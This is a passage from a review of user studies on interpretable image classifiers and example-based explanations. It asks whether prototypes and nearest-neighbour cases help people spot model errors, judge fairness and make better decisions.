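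For the part-prototype networks, the distinction task included only correct predictions, so participants could succeed by working out which class the network favoured, without detecting any errors. With GradCAM explanations, people picked the correct class 71% of the time when the network was right, but only 26% of the time, about chance, when it was wrong. ProtoPNet has no figure for wrong predictions, so its 54.5% on correct ones isn't evidence that people would notice its mistakes.

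Participants scored low on ProtoTree in this task because they had trouble judging likeness, not because they had trouble following the tree's logic. The full tree has 511 decision points, so Kim and colleagues let the network make the early decisions and left only the last two to participants. For each one, participants judged whether a prototype was present in the photograph. They needed both answers right to reach the correct class, and they scored 33.8%. If the two judgements were equally hard and independent, participants got each one right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% by chance. In a separate exercise with a simple decision tree, they scored 86.5%.

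Davoodi and colleagues' third test gave far higher scores, but it was a simulation task. Participants saw the ten prototypes that had matched a photograph most strongly, with a number for each prototype's class and a confidence score, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right at least 85% of the time for every network except ProtoPool. Participants could do this without looking at the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 14 and three to class 52, the network almost certainly chose class 14. People can evidently follow how the network adds up its evidence, but they might not see any of the resemblances that make up that evidence.

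HIVE hid the scores, so participants had to judge likeness but couldn't reproduce the network's decision. Davoodi and colleagues displayed the scores and class numbers, so participants could reproduce the decision without judging likeness. Neither the third test nor the ProtoSSL ratings measured whether participants would reject a wrong prediction.

ProtoPool's 49% has more than one possible cause. Its prototypes belong to several classes at once, so participants saw up to three class numbers for each and had a harder sum to do. ProtoPool also spreads its evidence across many prototypes. With only its ten strongest, it reproduced its original decision for 12% of bird photographs, and with 100 of its 202, for 39%. Davoodi and colleagues tested people only on photographs where ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the decision, but for most of ProtoPool's bird classifications, a display of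 ten would have been incomplete. ProtoPool was also the least accurate network on cars, at 49.5%, while the others all reached at least 70%.

Participants in HIVE liked having explanations despite doing badly with them. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one, such as driving.

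### Why closeness inside a network can be invisible

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, offer an explanation for these results. A part-prototype network scores the distance $d$ between two lists of numbers, not the likeness between two pictures. ProtoPNet's similarity score, as they write it, is

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a score of 4, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as very high, needs a distance of about 0.02. Nothing in the formula refers to what a person can see. For the explanation to work, patches with a high score would have to look alike to people, and patches that look alike to people would have to get a high score. Hoffmann and colleagues found counterexamples to both.

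They took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They then searched for slight changes to the pixels that would move the match away from the head. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, so the changes were invisible. After the changes, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had for the head, and ProtoPNet still classified the bird correctly.

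This required deliberate tampering, which an ordinary user is unlikely to encounter. The second experiment is closer to real life. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of a randomly chosen half of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves faint traces in an image, and the network learned to use them. When they replaced the compressed test photographs with the originals, which look almost the same, the similarity scores fell sharply and the network became less accurate.

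The display didn't show this. A person would have seen two birds' heads side by side and found the match convincing, although the network had matched them partly by file format. Similarly, a network in a hospital could match scans partly by machine if most patients with a disease were scanned on the same one. High ratings for convincing matches, like those for ProtoSSL, can't rule this out, because they measure whether two patches look alike to a person and not whether the network matched them for that reason.

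Nothing in a network's training requires its prototypes to look like the image patches they match. Davoodi and colleagues explain that the network only has to place a patch closer to the right class than to the others. If a patch is at distance 5 from the right prototype and at distance 9 from all the rest, the classification is correct, even though a distance of 5 may correspond to no resemblance at all. They trained TesNet on the seven animal groups with one prototype per group, and it reached about 88% accuracy although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that, on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and other solids, ProtoPNet classified accurately even though all of its prototypes for one class showed background.

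### What the proposed remedies would fix

Some remedies change only the display. Prototypical relevance propagation traces a similarity score back through the network to the pixels that produced it, instead of enlarging a coarse grid over the image. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tried it on a duck called the red-breasted merganser, it highlighted the beak, while ProtoPNet's own display had marked the back of the head. They found the combination incoherent and the method inconclusive, but they relied on their own inspection and did not test it with users. If the new highlight is accurate, the original display was misleading. A better display can help people notice a bad match, but it does not improve the match itself.

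Hoffmann and colleagues report that ProtoPNet becomes more robust, but loses some accuracy, if it also trains on altered images, including images with the kind of noise they used to move the match from head to stomach. This is sensible protection against compression and camera noise, but a network that is robust to noise can still match patches by the colour of the sky. Restricting prototypes to the foreground, which *The Co-12 Recipe* mentions, addresses that problem directly and would help with prototypes that show nothing relevant. A foreground patch can still match the wrong part of a bird, however.

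ProtoSSL goes further because it learns prototypes before the network has any labels, which leads to different patterns becoming prototypes. Song and colleagues suspect that training with labels favours patterns that separate the classes well, whether or not a person would consider them typical. Their comparison fits this idea. ProtoSSL was slightly less accurate than the usual method at first, but after further training on labelled ECGs it scored 0.911, against 0.900 for the usual method. However, the students judged the version without that further training. Because the further training adjusts the prototypes to the labels again, it might undo some of what the students liked.

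## Do examples change what people believe about a model?

Examples change people's opinions of a model, but not always favourably. In the studies below, examples made predictions more convincing, made a drawing program seem more capable and made a classifier's mistakes look less wrong. But they made decisions about loans, insurance and bail seem less fair than other explanations did. Most of these studies measured only how favourable people's opinions were, so they don't show whether examples made those opinions more accurate.

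### A case against a rule

Case-based reasoning makes predictions by retrieving similar past cases and reusing their outcomes. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built such a system to predict people's blood-alcohol levels. They compared predictions with a similar case, with a rule, and with no explanation. A case might describe someone of the same weight who drank the same amount and give that person's measured level. A rule might state how much alcohol puts a person of a certain weight over the limit.

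The cases scored significantly better than the rules. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) later cited this result to support the claim that cases are more convincing than rules in some domains. But if a prediction is wrong, a convincing explanation could persuade someone to drive when they shouldn't. The system had an advantage over most of those described below because it actually based its predictions on similar cases.

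The same group soon decided that the most similar case was often not enough. In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) added a measure of how likely the prediction was to be correct and a text explaining how the feature values in the two cases were related. For instance, users could read that the new drinker would probably have a higher level because the earlier one was heavier. In a preliminary evaluation, users' confidence depended on the system being right, and notes of caution seemed to reduce that confidence.

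Nugent and colleagues wanted to instil confidence, so they describe this as damage to it. But if the system is wrong more often when it is uncertain, users should be less confident in those predictions. An evaluation that counts every loss of confidence as a failure will favour explanations that hide the system's uncertainty.

### A drawing game

QuickDraw is an online platform where people draw a picture and see whether a neural network recognises it. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation there with 1,150 users. Both used drawings from the network's training data.

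Suppose a user draws an avocado and the network classifies it as a pear. A normative explanation shows her how other people usually draw avocados, the class she intended. A comparative explanation shows her drawings of pears that resemble her sketch, because pear is the class the network predicted.

When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who received normative explanations felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve users' opinions of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised users. For example, a user who drew an avocado with its stone may be puzzled to see it matched with pears.

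The normative examples may have worked by leading people to blame their own drawings instead of the network. Someone who sees a page of neat avocados can conclude that she drew hers badly and that the network's failure was understandable. She may be right, but the avocados don't show what the network did with her sketch, while the pears at least show which mistake it made. A good network and a bad one could both fail on her sketch and show her the same avocados.

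Whether the higher opinion was more accurate depends on how good the network was. Imagine that users without examples expect it to recognise 60% of their drawings, and that normative examples raise this to 75%. The examples have made users' expectations more accurate if the network recognises 80%, but less accurate if it recognises 55%. A rating of perceived capability would go up by the same amount in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could ask users to predict how many of their next twenty drawings the network will recognise, and compare the predictions with the results.

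Perceived understanding has a similar problem. A user may feel that she understands the network because she now knows what an avocado should look like, even though she couldn't say which drawings it will get wrong. She might still draw a better avocado next time, which would be useful in a drawing game, but that benefit concerns her behaviour rather than her opinions.

### Mistakes that look less wrong

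*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, that used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit has a correct label, which makes it easier to check people's opinions. A neural network classified the digits, and some participants also saw similar digits from the training data.

The researchers chose these examples with what they call a twin system, which pairs a network with a case-based reasoner. The system estimates how much each feature of the digit affected the network's output, then uses those estimates as weights to find the nearest neighbours.

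In both experiments, participants who saw examples judged the network's mistakes to be more correct. This may be because the examples resemble the misclassified digit. If somebody writes a 4 with a closed top and the network classifies it as a 9, the 4's nearest neighbours may be 9s with straight stems, which look much like it. A participant who sees them may think that 9 was a fair answer, or even the right one.

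It can be accurate to call a mistake reasonable, since some handwriting is ambiguous, but calling it correct is an error. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, asked about correctness and reasonableness separately, so participants could have called an answer wrong but reasonable. The examples still made mistakes seem "less incorrect". This wording suggests that participants judged the mistakes less harshly, not that they generally took them for correct answers. Some participants may also have used the correctness scale to express sympathy with the network. Even so, the examples moved participants' judgements in the wrong direction on correctness, the one question with a known answer.

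In the experiment with photographs of meals, by contrast, people caught more errors when shown examples than when shown ingredient lists, but the researchers had designed those examples themselves. The twin system instead picks its neighbours by the features that led the network to its answer, so if those features were misleading, the neighbours are likely to mislead in the same way.

Trust depended instead on the error rate. Ford and colleagues found that once it rose above about 4%, or one mistake in 25 digits, participants trusted the classifier less and considered it less correct and less reasonable overall. Unlike the change in how they saw individual mistakes, this loss of trust was justified, because a classifier that makes more mistakes deserves less trust. It also fits Nugent and colleagues' finding that correctness matters for users' confidence.

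The 2021 paper reports three studies, with error rates from 3% to 60%, that found the same pattern. Examples affected only how people saw the errors. They did not increase people's trust in the system, and trust fell at error rates of 3% and above. But the paper is not an independent replication, because it shares three authors with the earlier one and both tested a twin system on the same collection of digits. A different team would need to find the same effect with different data before anyone could assume it holds for examples in general.

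Digits are also unusual because nearly everyone can read them. A participant who sees a 4 labelled as a 9 can check the examples against her own knowledge. Someone looking at an unfamiliar script or a medical scan has much less knowledge to draw on, so similar cases might persuade her more. Ford and Keane (2022) studied this question using written numbers that were more or less familiar to participants. They note that very little hard evidence exists on whether people with different levels of knowledge understand such explanations differently.

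If examples lead people to excuse individual mistakes without changing their opinion of the system, a questionnaire about trust won't detect this effect. A developer looking for faults may overlook an error because the examples make it look natural. An end user could be more likely to accept a wrong output for the same reason, although people can judge a mistake leniently without acting on it.

### Is it fair to judge someone by a similar case?

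The next two studies asked whether a decision about a person was fair. They concern the people whom a decision affects, such as loan applicants, more than the people who use the model. Both compared four styles of explanation:

| Style | What it tells the person |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each feature counted for or against them |
| Sensitivity | What would have had to be different to change the decision |
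| Demographic | How people in the same categories, such as age group, turned out |
| Case-based | What happened to a similar person in the training data |

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional stories in which a computer made a decision about someone, always with a bad outcome. In one, an insurer refuses its lowest price to Sarah, who is 35, has driven for 17 years and was once in an accident that wasn't her fault. The case-based explanation she receives describes Claire, a previous customer aged 38 who had a similar driving record and was in an accident the following year.

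Nineteen people discussed such stories in a laboratory. Some objected to any use of statistics to judge a person. Case-based explanations in particular drew the objection that a similar person may have had different circumstances. Discussing a man who was refused a promotion, one participant said that a colleague's bad performance did not mean the man would perform badly too.

In an online experiment, 325 people each saw 12 stories with one style of explanation or with none. They rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style made little difference except to ratings of the fairness of the process in the loan stories (p = 0.046) and the appropriateness of the factors (p = 0.001). With several questions and four kinds of story, a p-value of 0.046 could easily arise by chance.

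The results changed when people could compare explanation styles. Another 65 participants read about four lenders or four insurers that had turned down the same person, each explaining its decision in a different style. Style now affected ratings of fairness and of the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations consistently scored lower than sensitivity explanations, and sometimes lower than the other two styles.

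This difference between the experiments more likely comes from people comparing explanations than from a more sensitive test. Next to an explanation that tells Sarah how to get a lower price, the story of Claire's accident looks like a poor answer. The test was probably less sensitive, because the degrees of freedom suggest that Binns and colleagues treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four people, which usually makes real differences harder to detect. Most people who receive a refusal see only one explanation, so the first experiment is the better guide for them. The reported tests also seem to compare the four styles only with one another, not with the group without explanations, so they don't show whether a similar case is worse than no explanation.

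*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used a real model instead of invented stories. The model predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, based on their age, race, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, and was right about 67% of the time. The case-based explanation gave the number of people in the training data with exactly the same features as the defendant, and the percentage of them whose outcome matched the prediction. If nobody matched exactly, it described the nearest neighbour.

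The researchers recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers, about 40 for each explanation style. Each worker judged six predictions and rated the fairness of each from 1 to 7. The workers rated case-based explanations as less fair than input influence (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08), but only in an analysis that accounted for their prior attitudes. Dodge and colleagues conclude that people generally see case-based explanations as less fair. That conclusion is too strong, because neither p-value is below the usual 0.05. This study also had no group without explanations.

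### Bad explanation or bad model?

A low rating has two possible readings. The explanation may have failed, by making a sound decision look arbitrary. Or it may have worked, by revealing a real weakness in the model. An average rating can't distinguish between them, but researchers can do so if they know which decisions are flawed. Here is how ratings might look in each case, with invented numbers:

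| | Sound decisions | Flawed decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another explanation | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Examples, if people simply dislike them | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Examples, if they reveal the flaw | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Dodge and colleagues could make this comparison because they had identified predictions that would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. Each worker judged two of these and four others. Workers rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair, and the difference was larger with case-based explanations (p = 0.07) and sensitivity explanations (p = 0.02) than with input influence. The table thus contains hints that workers generally disliked case-based explanations and that these explanations were better at revealing flaws, but neither pattern is statistically secure.

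The second hint is also hard to interpret because the race-dependent predictions were all close calls, with the original model's confidence averaging 52%. For a close call, the case-based explanation probably shows that only about half of the matching people had the predicted outcome. Workers may have given a low rating because of that percentage, without realising that race had made the difference, whereas a sensitivity explanation shows that the prediction would change if the defendant's race did. Researchers would need to test close calls in which race played no part to find out what the workers were reacting to.

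One participant's complaint combined a good criticism of a prediction with a misunderstanding of the model. The participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom just over half had reoffended. If 12 of the 22 reoffended, the 95% interval for the true rate among such people runs from about 34% to 75%, so those cases give little reason to predict either outcome. But the explanation had misled the participant into thinking the model relied on only those 22 people. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature, and it had learned those weights from 4,222 people.

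This mismatch can also produce explanations that contradict the prediction. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome. Since a logistic regression doesn't fit each combination of features separately, it can predict that someone will reoffend when most people with the same features did not. If only a few people match, the model may still be right, because it was fitted to everyone else's data too, but if a thousand match, the contradiction would be strong evidence that the model is wrong about that group. A person who sees only a percentage can't tell how many people matched, so she can't judge how strong the evidence is.

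In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (2022), Jonathan Dodge, the first author of the 2019 study, takes the low ratings as a sign that the method itself is defective. His main objection is that it implies a decision process most models don't use. He considers it accurate only for models that use nearest neighbours, and told an interviewer that with other models "you are lying to people". This would fit the good result for blood alcohol, where the system did base its predictions on similar cases. But participants in that experiment gave their opinion of blood-alcohol predictions rather than the fairness of a bail decision, which could explain the difference equally well.

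He also argues that users prefer the alternatives, but the evidence for this is thin. A survey he cites, by Keane and Kenny, examined 1,102 papers on example-based explanations and found fewer than five with adequate user testing. Preference is also a doubtful guide to which explanation to use. In the 2019 study, input-influence explanations gave people who already trusted machine learning more confidence that the predictions were fair, although about half the participants were judging a model that counted being African American as a sign of higher risk. About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral to use race, and they didn't rate the original model as less fair than a version whose bias the researchers had reduced.

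His objection about missing information is harder to assign to either reading. Two drivers may look almost identical in an insurer's records and differ in how much they drink, so the distance between them means little. Participants in both studies had similar doubts, and one asked whether anyone is "really identical if more things considered". However, the model uses the same records, so it lacks the missing facts too. Someone who rates Sarah's refusal as unfair because Claire may have been a different kind of driver has found a weakness in the model, which they might not have thought of after reading an explanation listing feature weights.

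## Do nearest neighbours improve the decisions people make with a model?

Nearest neighbours sometimes improve people's decisions, mostly when people can compare the cases for themselves. In experiments with leaves and birds, people who saw well-chosen training cases followed fewer wrong predictions. In an experiment on insulin doses, examples made people follow more advice but didn't significantly improve their decisions. In another on loan applications, examples had no measurable effect. None of these experiments required participants to be experts in the task, although some participants knew a lot about machine learning.

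### How a neighbour can reveal or hide an error

A person shown a nearest neighbour can check its label and how closely it resembles the case in question. Suppose the spam filter lets through a message asking for a customs fee, but the message's two nearest neighbours are parcel scams with almost the same wording, both labelled spam. The recipient then has a good reason to delete the message despite the filter's decision.

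Now suppose a friend emails someone about splitting a restaurant bill, and the filter puts the email in the spam folder. The nearest neighbours are a loan offer and a fake invoice, both labelled spam. The recipient can see that they share only words like "pay" and "transfer" with her friend's email. She can infer that the filter has learned from few emails like this one, and she moves it to her inbox.

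Neighbours can also make an error more convincing. Suppose the filter marks a genuine delivery notice as spam, and the nearest neighbours are two courier scams, correctly labelled spam, that copied the wording of real notices. The only important difference between the scams and the notice is the sender's address, which the display leaves out. The recipient sees no reason to doubt the filter and misses her delivery. The misread digits in the experiments by Ford, Kenny and their colleagues may have seemed less wrong for the same reason.

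Even a neighbour's label that contradicts the filter is weak evidence of an error. Suppose the filter is right about 80 of 100 emails, and the nearest neighbour's label is right 70% of the time, whether or not the filter is. The label contradicts the filter on 14 of its 20 wrong verdicts and on 24 of its 80 right ones. A contradiction therefore raises the chance of an error from 20% to 37% (14 out of 38), so the filter is still probably right. A recipient who rejected the verdict whenever the label contradicted it would be copying the neighbours' labels, and her accuracy would fall to 70%. To do better than the filter, she has to work out which contradictions point to real errors, using information that wasn't available to the filter.

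Contradictions are more useful in an experiment where the filter makes many errors. If the filter is wrong about half of the emails participants see, 70% of the contradictions occur on emails it got wrong.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that neighbours are just as reliable when the filter is wrong. Neighbours chosen using the filter's own features, as in the twin system, tend to share its mistakes. Neighbours chosen by a different measure of similarity may contradict the filter more often, but they show less about how it works.

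### Comparing pictures

In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (2020), Yang, Huang and colleagues asked 33 employees of a US national laboratory to imagine they were assistant botanists. A classifier with 71% accuracy identified each leaf as one of ten species, and participants decided whether to follow it. After each decision, they learned whether the classifier had been right.

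Each participant worked through eight conditions in two sessions, with 27 scored leaves in each condition. The classifier classified 20 of the 27 correctly. In two conditions, participants saw no training examples. In the other six, they saw training leaves as either photographs or rose charts (circular charts of a leaf's 14 measurements), arranged in a grid, a tree or a network.

To choose the leaves, Yang and colleagues linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours, typically eight, and traced the shortest paths outwards from the leaf being classified. Each path ran through leaves of the predicted species and stopped at the first leaf of another species. They discarded paths that never reached one. Participants therefore saw both leaves that supported the prediction and the closest leaves that didn't. If a leaf of another species looked like a better match, the prediction was probably wrong.

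Yang and colleagues report that the examples increased the share of good decisions (Cohen's d = 0.84, 95% interval 0.58 to 1.11) and reduced over-reliance (d = −1.01, 95% interval −1.66 to −0.42). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is usually considered a large effect. Photographs also reduced under-reliance (d = −0.41), while the result for rose charts was inconclusive. With an effective explanation, participants made almost no bad decisions.

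Photographs worked much better than rose charts (d = 1.90 for good decisions), even though the charts showed exactly the measurements that the classifier used. Yang and colleagues point out that a photograph contains more than those 14 measurements. A participant could notice the vein pattern, for example, and correct a mistake that the classifier could not avoid. The layout mattered less. With photographs, all three layouts led to about equally good decisions, although people found the grid most helpful. With rose charts, the tree led to better decisions than the grid.

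These results are encouraging, but the task was favourable. Participants could look for the best match among the photographs displayed, so a random photograph of each likely species might have worked nearly as well, and the study had no such control. Rejecting a prediction didn't require naming the right species, so it was easier than classifying the leaf. Since nobody classified leaves without the classifier, the study can't show directly that people did better with it than alone. Yang and colleagues report over-reliance as a share of all 27 leaves, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with those from other studies. A figure of 10% would mean that people followed about 39% of the seven wrong predictions.

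*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Giang Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared neighbours with heatmaps on both ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the classifier. One task used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and the other used photographs of dog breeds.

Heatmaps were no more effective than the nearest training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. A heatmap over a dog's ears shows that the classifier relied on them, but not what another breed's ears look like. Someone who doesn't know the breeds can at least compare two photographs. In the study, the automatic scores researchers use to rank heatmaps also correlated poorly with how well people did using the heatmaps.

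Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that compare patches of a new image with patches of training images before making a prediction. Participants could see which patches the classifier had paired. They found these pairings more useful than whole nearest neighbours, and rejected wrong predictions more accurately with them than with any other method in the study. On both ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs, people and classifier together were more accurate than either alone.

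This seems to conflict with the studies of part-prototype networks, in which people rejected most of the matches between patches. But a match that looks wrong is useful if the prediction is also wrong, and Davoodi and colleagues didn't test whether the two went together.

The group's next experiment tested whether people miss a classifier's errors when all the neighbours they see come from the predicted class, as was often the case in earlier displays. Suppose a classifier mistakes a clay-coloured sparrow for a Brewer's sparrow. A person who sees five Brewer's sparrows may think they look close enough, because she has never seen the alternative. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead took neighbours from several of the most probable classes. The display would then include clay-coloured sparrows too, and the person could choose the better match.

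These neighbours reduced over-reliance and made people's decisions more accurate than examples from the top class alone did. Under-reliance may have risen, but if so, people still gained more accuracy by rejecting wrong predictions than they lost by rejecting right ones. This is the best evidence here that the selection of neighbours matters, because both groups saw examples. It doesn't show that nearness matters, since random photographs from the same probable classes might also have revealed the alternatives.

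The same neighbours can also correct the classifier before anyone sees its prediction. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to score how closely the image resembles its neighbours, then multiplied the classifier's confidence by those scores. Suppose the classifier gives Brewer's sparrow 0.50 and clay-coloured sparrow 0.40, and the second network gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The products are 0.15 and 0.32, so the prediction changes to clay-coloured sparrow. This reweighting made classification more accurate on collections of bird, car and dog images. It also makes complementary performance harder to achieve, because the computer has already corrected some errors a person might have caught.

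### Past cases for an insulin dose

People may find it harder to compare cases that consist of facts and figures. Van der Waa and colleagues compared examples with if-then rules and with no explanation, using a fictional system that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. Participants saw three facts about each situation, such as the temperature, hours of sleep and planned exercise. A rule gave the threshold at which the advice would change. The examples were two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had.

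In the experiment on understanding, participants studied 18 situations and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved their predictions (p = 0.264). Rules did help them identify the fact that had decided the advice (p < 0.001), but examples were no better than having no explanation (p = 0.796). Room for improvement was limited because people without explanations already identified nearly 70% of the deciding facts, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The two past situations shown as examples could differ in several facts, so participants had to infer a threshold that the rule stated.

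A second group of 45 people made decisions with a system whose advice was right two-thirds of the time. Its errors came from slightly wrong thresholds. For instance, the correct dose increased above 26°C, but the system used a threshold of 31°C, so it could give wrong advice at 28°C. Participants received feedback on their first 18 decisions, which gave them a chance to learn where the advice failed, and then made 30 more without feedback.

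People followed the advice significantly more often with rules (p = 0.049) and with examples (p < 0.001) than without an explanation. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = 0.068). The accuracy of their decisions did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.192), although it was highest with examples.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. This is plausible, but their test counted how often people followed advice without separating right advice from wrong. Of the 30 decisions, the advice was right for about 20 and wrong for 10. If examples led someone to follow three more right pieces of advice and one more wrong one, she would make two more correct decisions overall. Her over-reliance would rise by 10 percentage points and her under-reliance would fall by 15. Following more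 advice can therefore be good or bad on balance, and the experiment was too small to show which it was.

The display may have encouraged over-reliance. It always showed one past situation that supported the advice and one that contradicted it, whether or not the advice was correct, so the labels could not help participants spot an error. Participants could learn something only by judging which situation was more like the present one, and they had no special knowledge of insulin to guide them. Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment also saw examples on both sides, but they could decide between them by eye.

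### What people know that the model doesn't

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while deciding whether to follow a model. Thirteen judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other 13 read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The income model was 80.8% accurate on test data, and the profession model 75.4%. Researchers later gave the income task to language models acting as simulated participants.

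After five practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 16 cases without the model. They then judged the same cases again in a different order with the model's prediction, eight with a feature-based explanation and eight with an example-based one. The feature-based explanation used LIME to score each personal detail or word. The example-based explanation showed the two nearest neighbours from the training data, with the true answer and the model's prediction for each.

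The researchers included extra model errors to study over-reliance, so the model was right about only 10 of the 16 cases. Copying the neighbours' true answers would have given the right answer 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions. The neighbours' answers were therefore no more reliable than the model on the cases participants saw, and participants had to reason about both.

Participants relied less on wrong predictions with examples than with feature scores. They achieved complementary performance with examples, but with feature scores they did no better than alone. Practice can't explain this difference, since participants repeated the cases with both kinds of explanation. But the study had no prediction-only condition, so the difference may have arisen because feature scores made decisions worse, not because examples made them better.

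The sample was also small. The 26 participants judged a total of 78 wrong predictions with each type of explanation, so a difference in over-reliance has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, even if all answers were independent. Cau and Spano (2025) summarise the income results more cautiously in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They report that when the model was right, people were more accurate with examples than alone, and that the increase in over-reliance with feature scores was only a trend.

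What participants said is more informative than the averages. Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the model:

- **About the outcome.** A participant who already had a strong opinion tended to dismiss a prediction that contradicted it. One knew that lorry drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and decided to ignore the model.
- **About the features.** Participants looked for flaws in the explanation. Some thought that age should count for more than education, and others combined details into facts that the table didn't list, such as the stage of someone's career.
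- **About the model's limits.** Participants looked for signs that a prediction was unreliable. A neighbour that the model had itself classified wrongly, for example, is a sign that it struggles with such cases.

When people had only a weak intuition and found nothing wrong with the explanation, they tended to accept the prediction. One participant who knew little about an occupation looked at the feature scores for a long time, found them believable and deferred to the model.

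Participants more often said their intuition was weak when they saw feature scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that the display was partly responsible, especially for biographies, where coloured highlights covered the text. One participant said the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. The neighbours appeared separately, so people could judge the case first and ignore the examples if they were already sure.

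The two explanations also led people to use their knowledge of features differently. When shown feature scores, participants considered whether they agreed with the model's reasoning, but when shown examples, they considered whether the neighbours were similar, giving more weight to the details they thought important. Someone who sees that a neighbour has the same job but is thirty years older may decide that the neighbour's income is irrelevant. Examples also gave people new information about the task, since each neighbour came with a true answer. A person who didn't know what a surveyor earns could learn something from the incomes of two surveyors, whereas a score for "surveyor" shows only how the word affected the model's prediction.

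These intuitions improve decisions only if they are right. One participant immediately chose the higher income because the person worked 55 hours a week, but many people work long hours for low pay. Participants could also talk themselves into accepting a prediction. When the model predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant decided that the person might be a professor of medicine.

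As in Buçinca and colleagues' interviews, thinking aloud may have made people pay more attention than usual. The participants may also have been better than most people at recognising an unreliable prediction, since 73% had graduate degrees and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. The researchers found no significant effect of background, but 26 people are too few to rule one out.

Other evidence favours feature-based explanations. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin (2021) found that examples improved appropriate reliance less than feature-based explanations did. In a later paper, Wang and Yin had people predict whether defendants would reoffend, and compared nearest neighbours with two kinds of feature score and with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case that would reverse the prediction. According to Cau and Spano, when people knew something about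 the subject, scores for each feature's contribution met more of the criteria for a good explanation, such as helping people understand the model and calibrate their trust.

Knowledge of the subject can therefore help with either type of explanation, because people need it to reject an implausible weight or an irrelevant neighbour. The examples also differed, since Chen and colleagues took the two nearest cases while Wang and Yin looked for cases with different true labels. If a set of examples always includes both labels, one of them will contradict the prediction whether or not the prediction is right, which was also the weakness of the two past situations in the insulin experiment.

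### Three similar loans

Cau and Spano tested neighbours on a much larger sample of 288 online participants, who decided whether to approve loans. They assigned each person to one of six conditions: no model, the model's advice alone, or the advice with examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. The model was 83% accurate on test data, but only five of the eight predictions participants saw were right. Participants first practised on eight other loans with feedback, then earned £0.12 for each correct decision in the main session.

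The examples were the applicant's three nearest neighbours, with every differing detail highlighted. They had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or how difficult people found the task. With about 48 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of around 10 percentage points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

The main problem was more likely the information in the display than its format. Participants saw what the model had predicted for each neighbour instead of whether the neighbour's loan had really been approved. A model that wrongly rejects one applicant may wrongly reject three similar ones too, and the display would then show four consistent rejections. Participants could therefore use it to spot inconsistent predictions, but not a consistent mistake. The format is a less likely explanation because counterfactuals appeared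 in an almost identical table and came closer to improving accuracy (p = 0.0149, against a threshold of 0.01), although participants found them harder to understand.

| Task | Accuracy on test data | Accuracy on the cases shown | What people saw with each example | Effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming leaves | 71% | 74% | Its true species, with other species included | Less over-reliance than with the prediction alone |
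| Insulin doses | Invented system | 67% | The advice that had proved correct | More advice followed than without an explanation; accuracy not significantly different |
| Incomes and professions | 81% and 75% | 62.5% | The true answer and the model's prediction | Less over-reliance than with feature scores |
| Loans | 83% | 62.5% | The model's prediction | None measurable |

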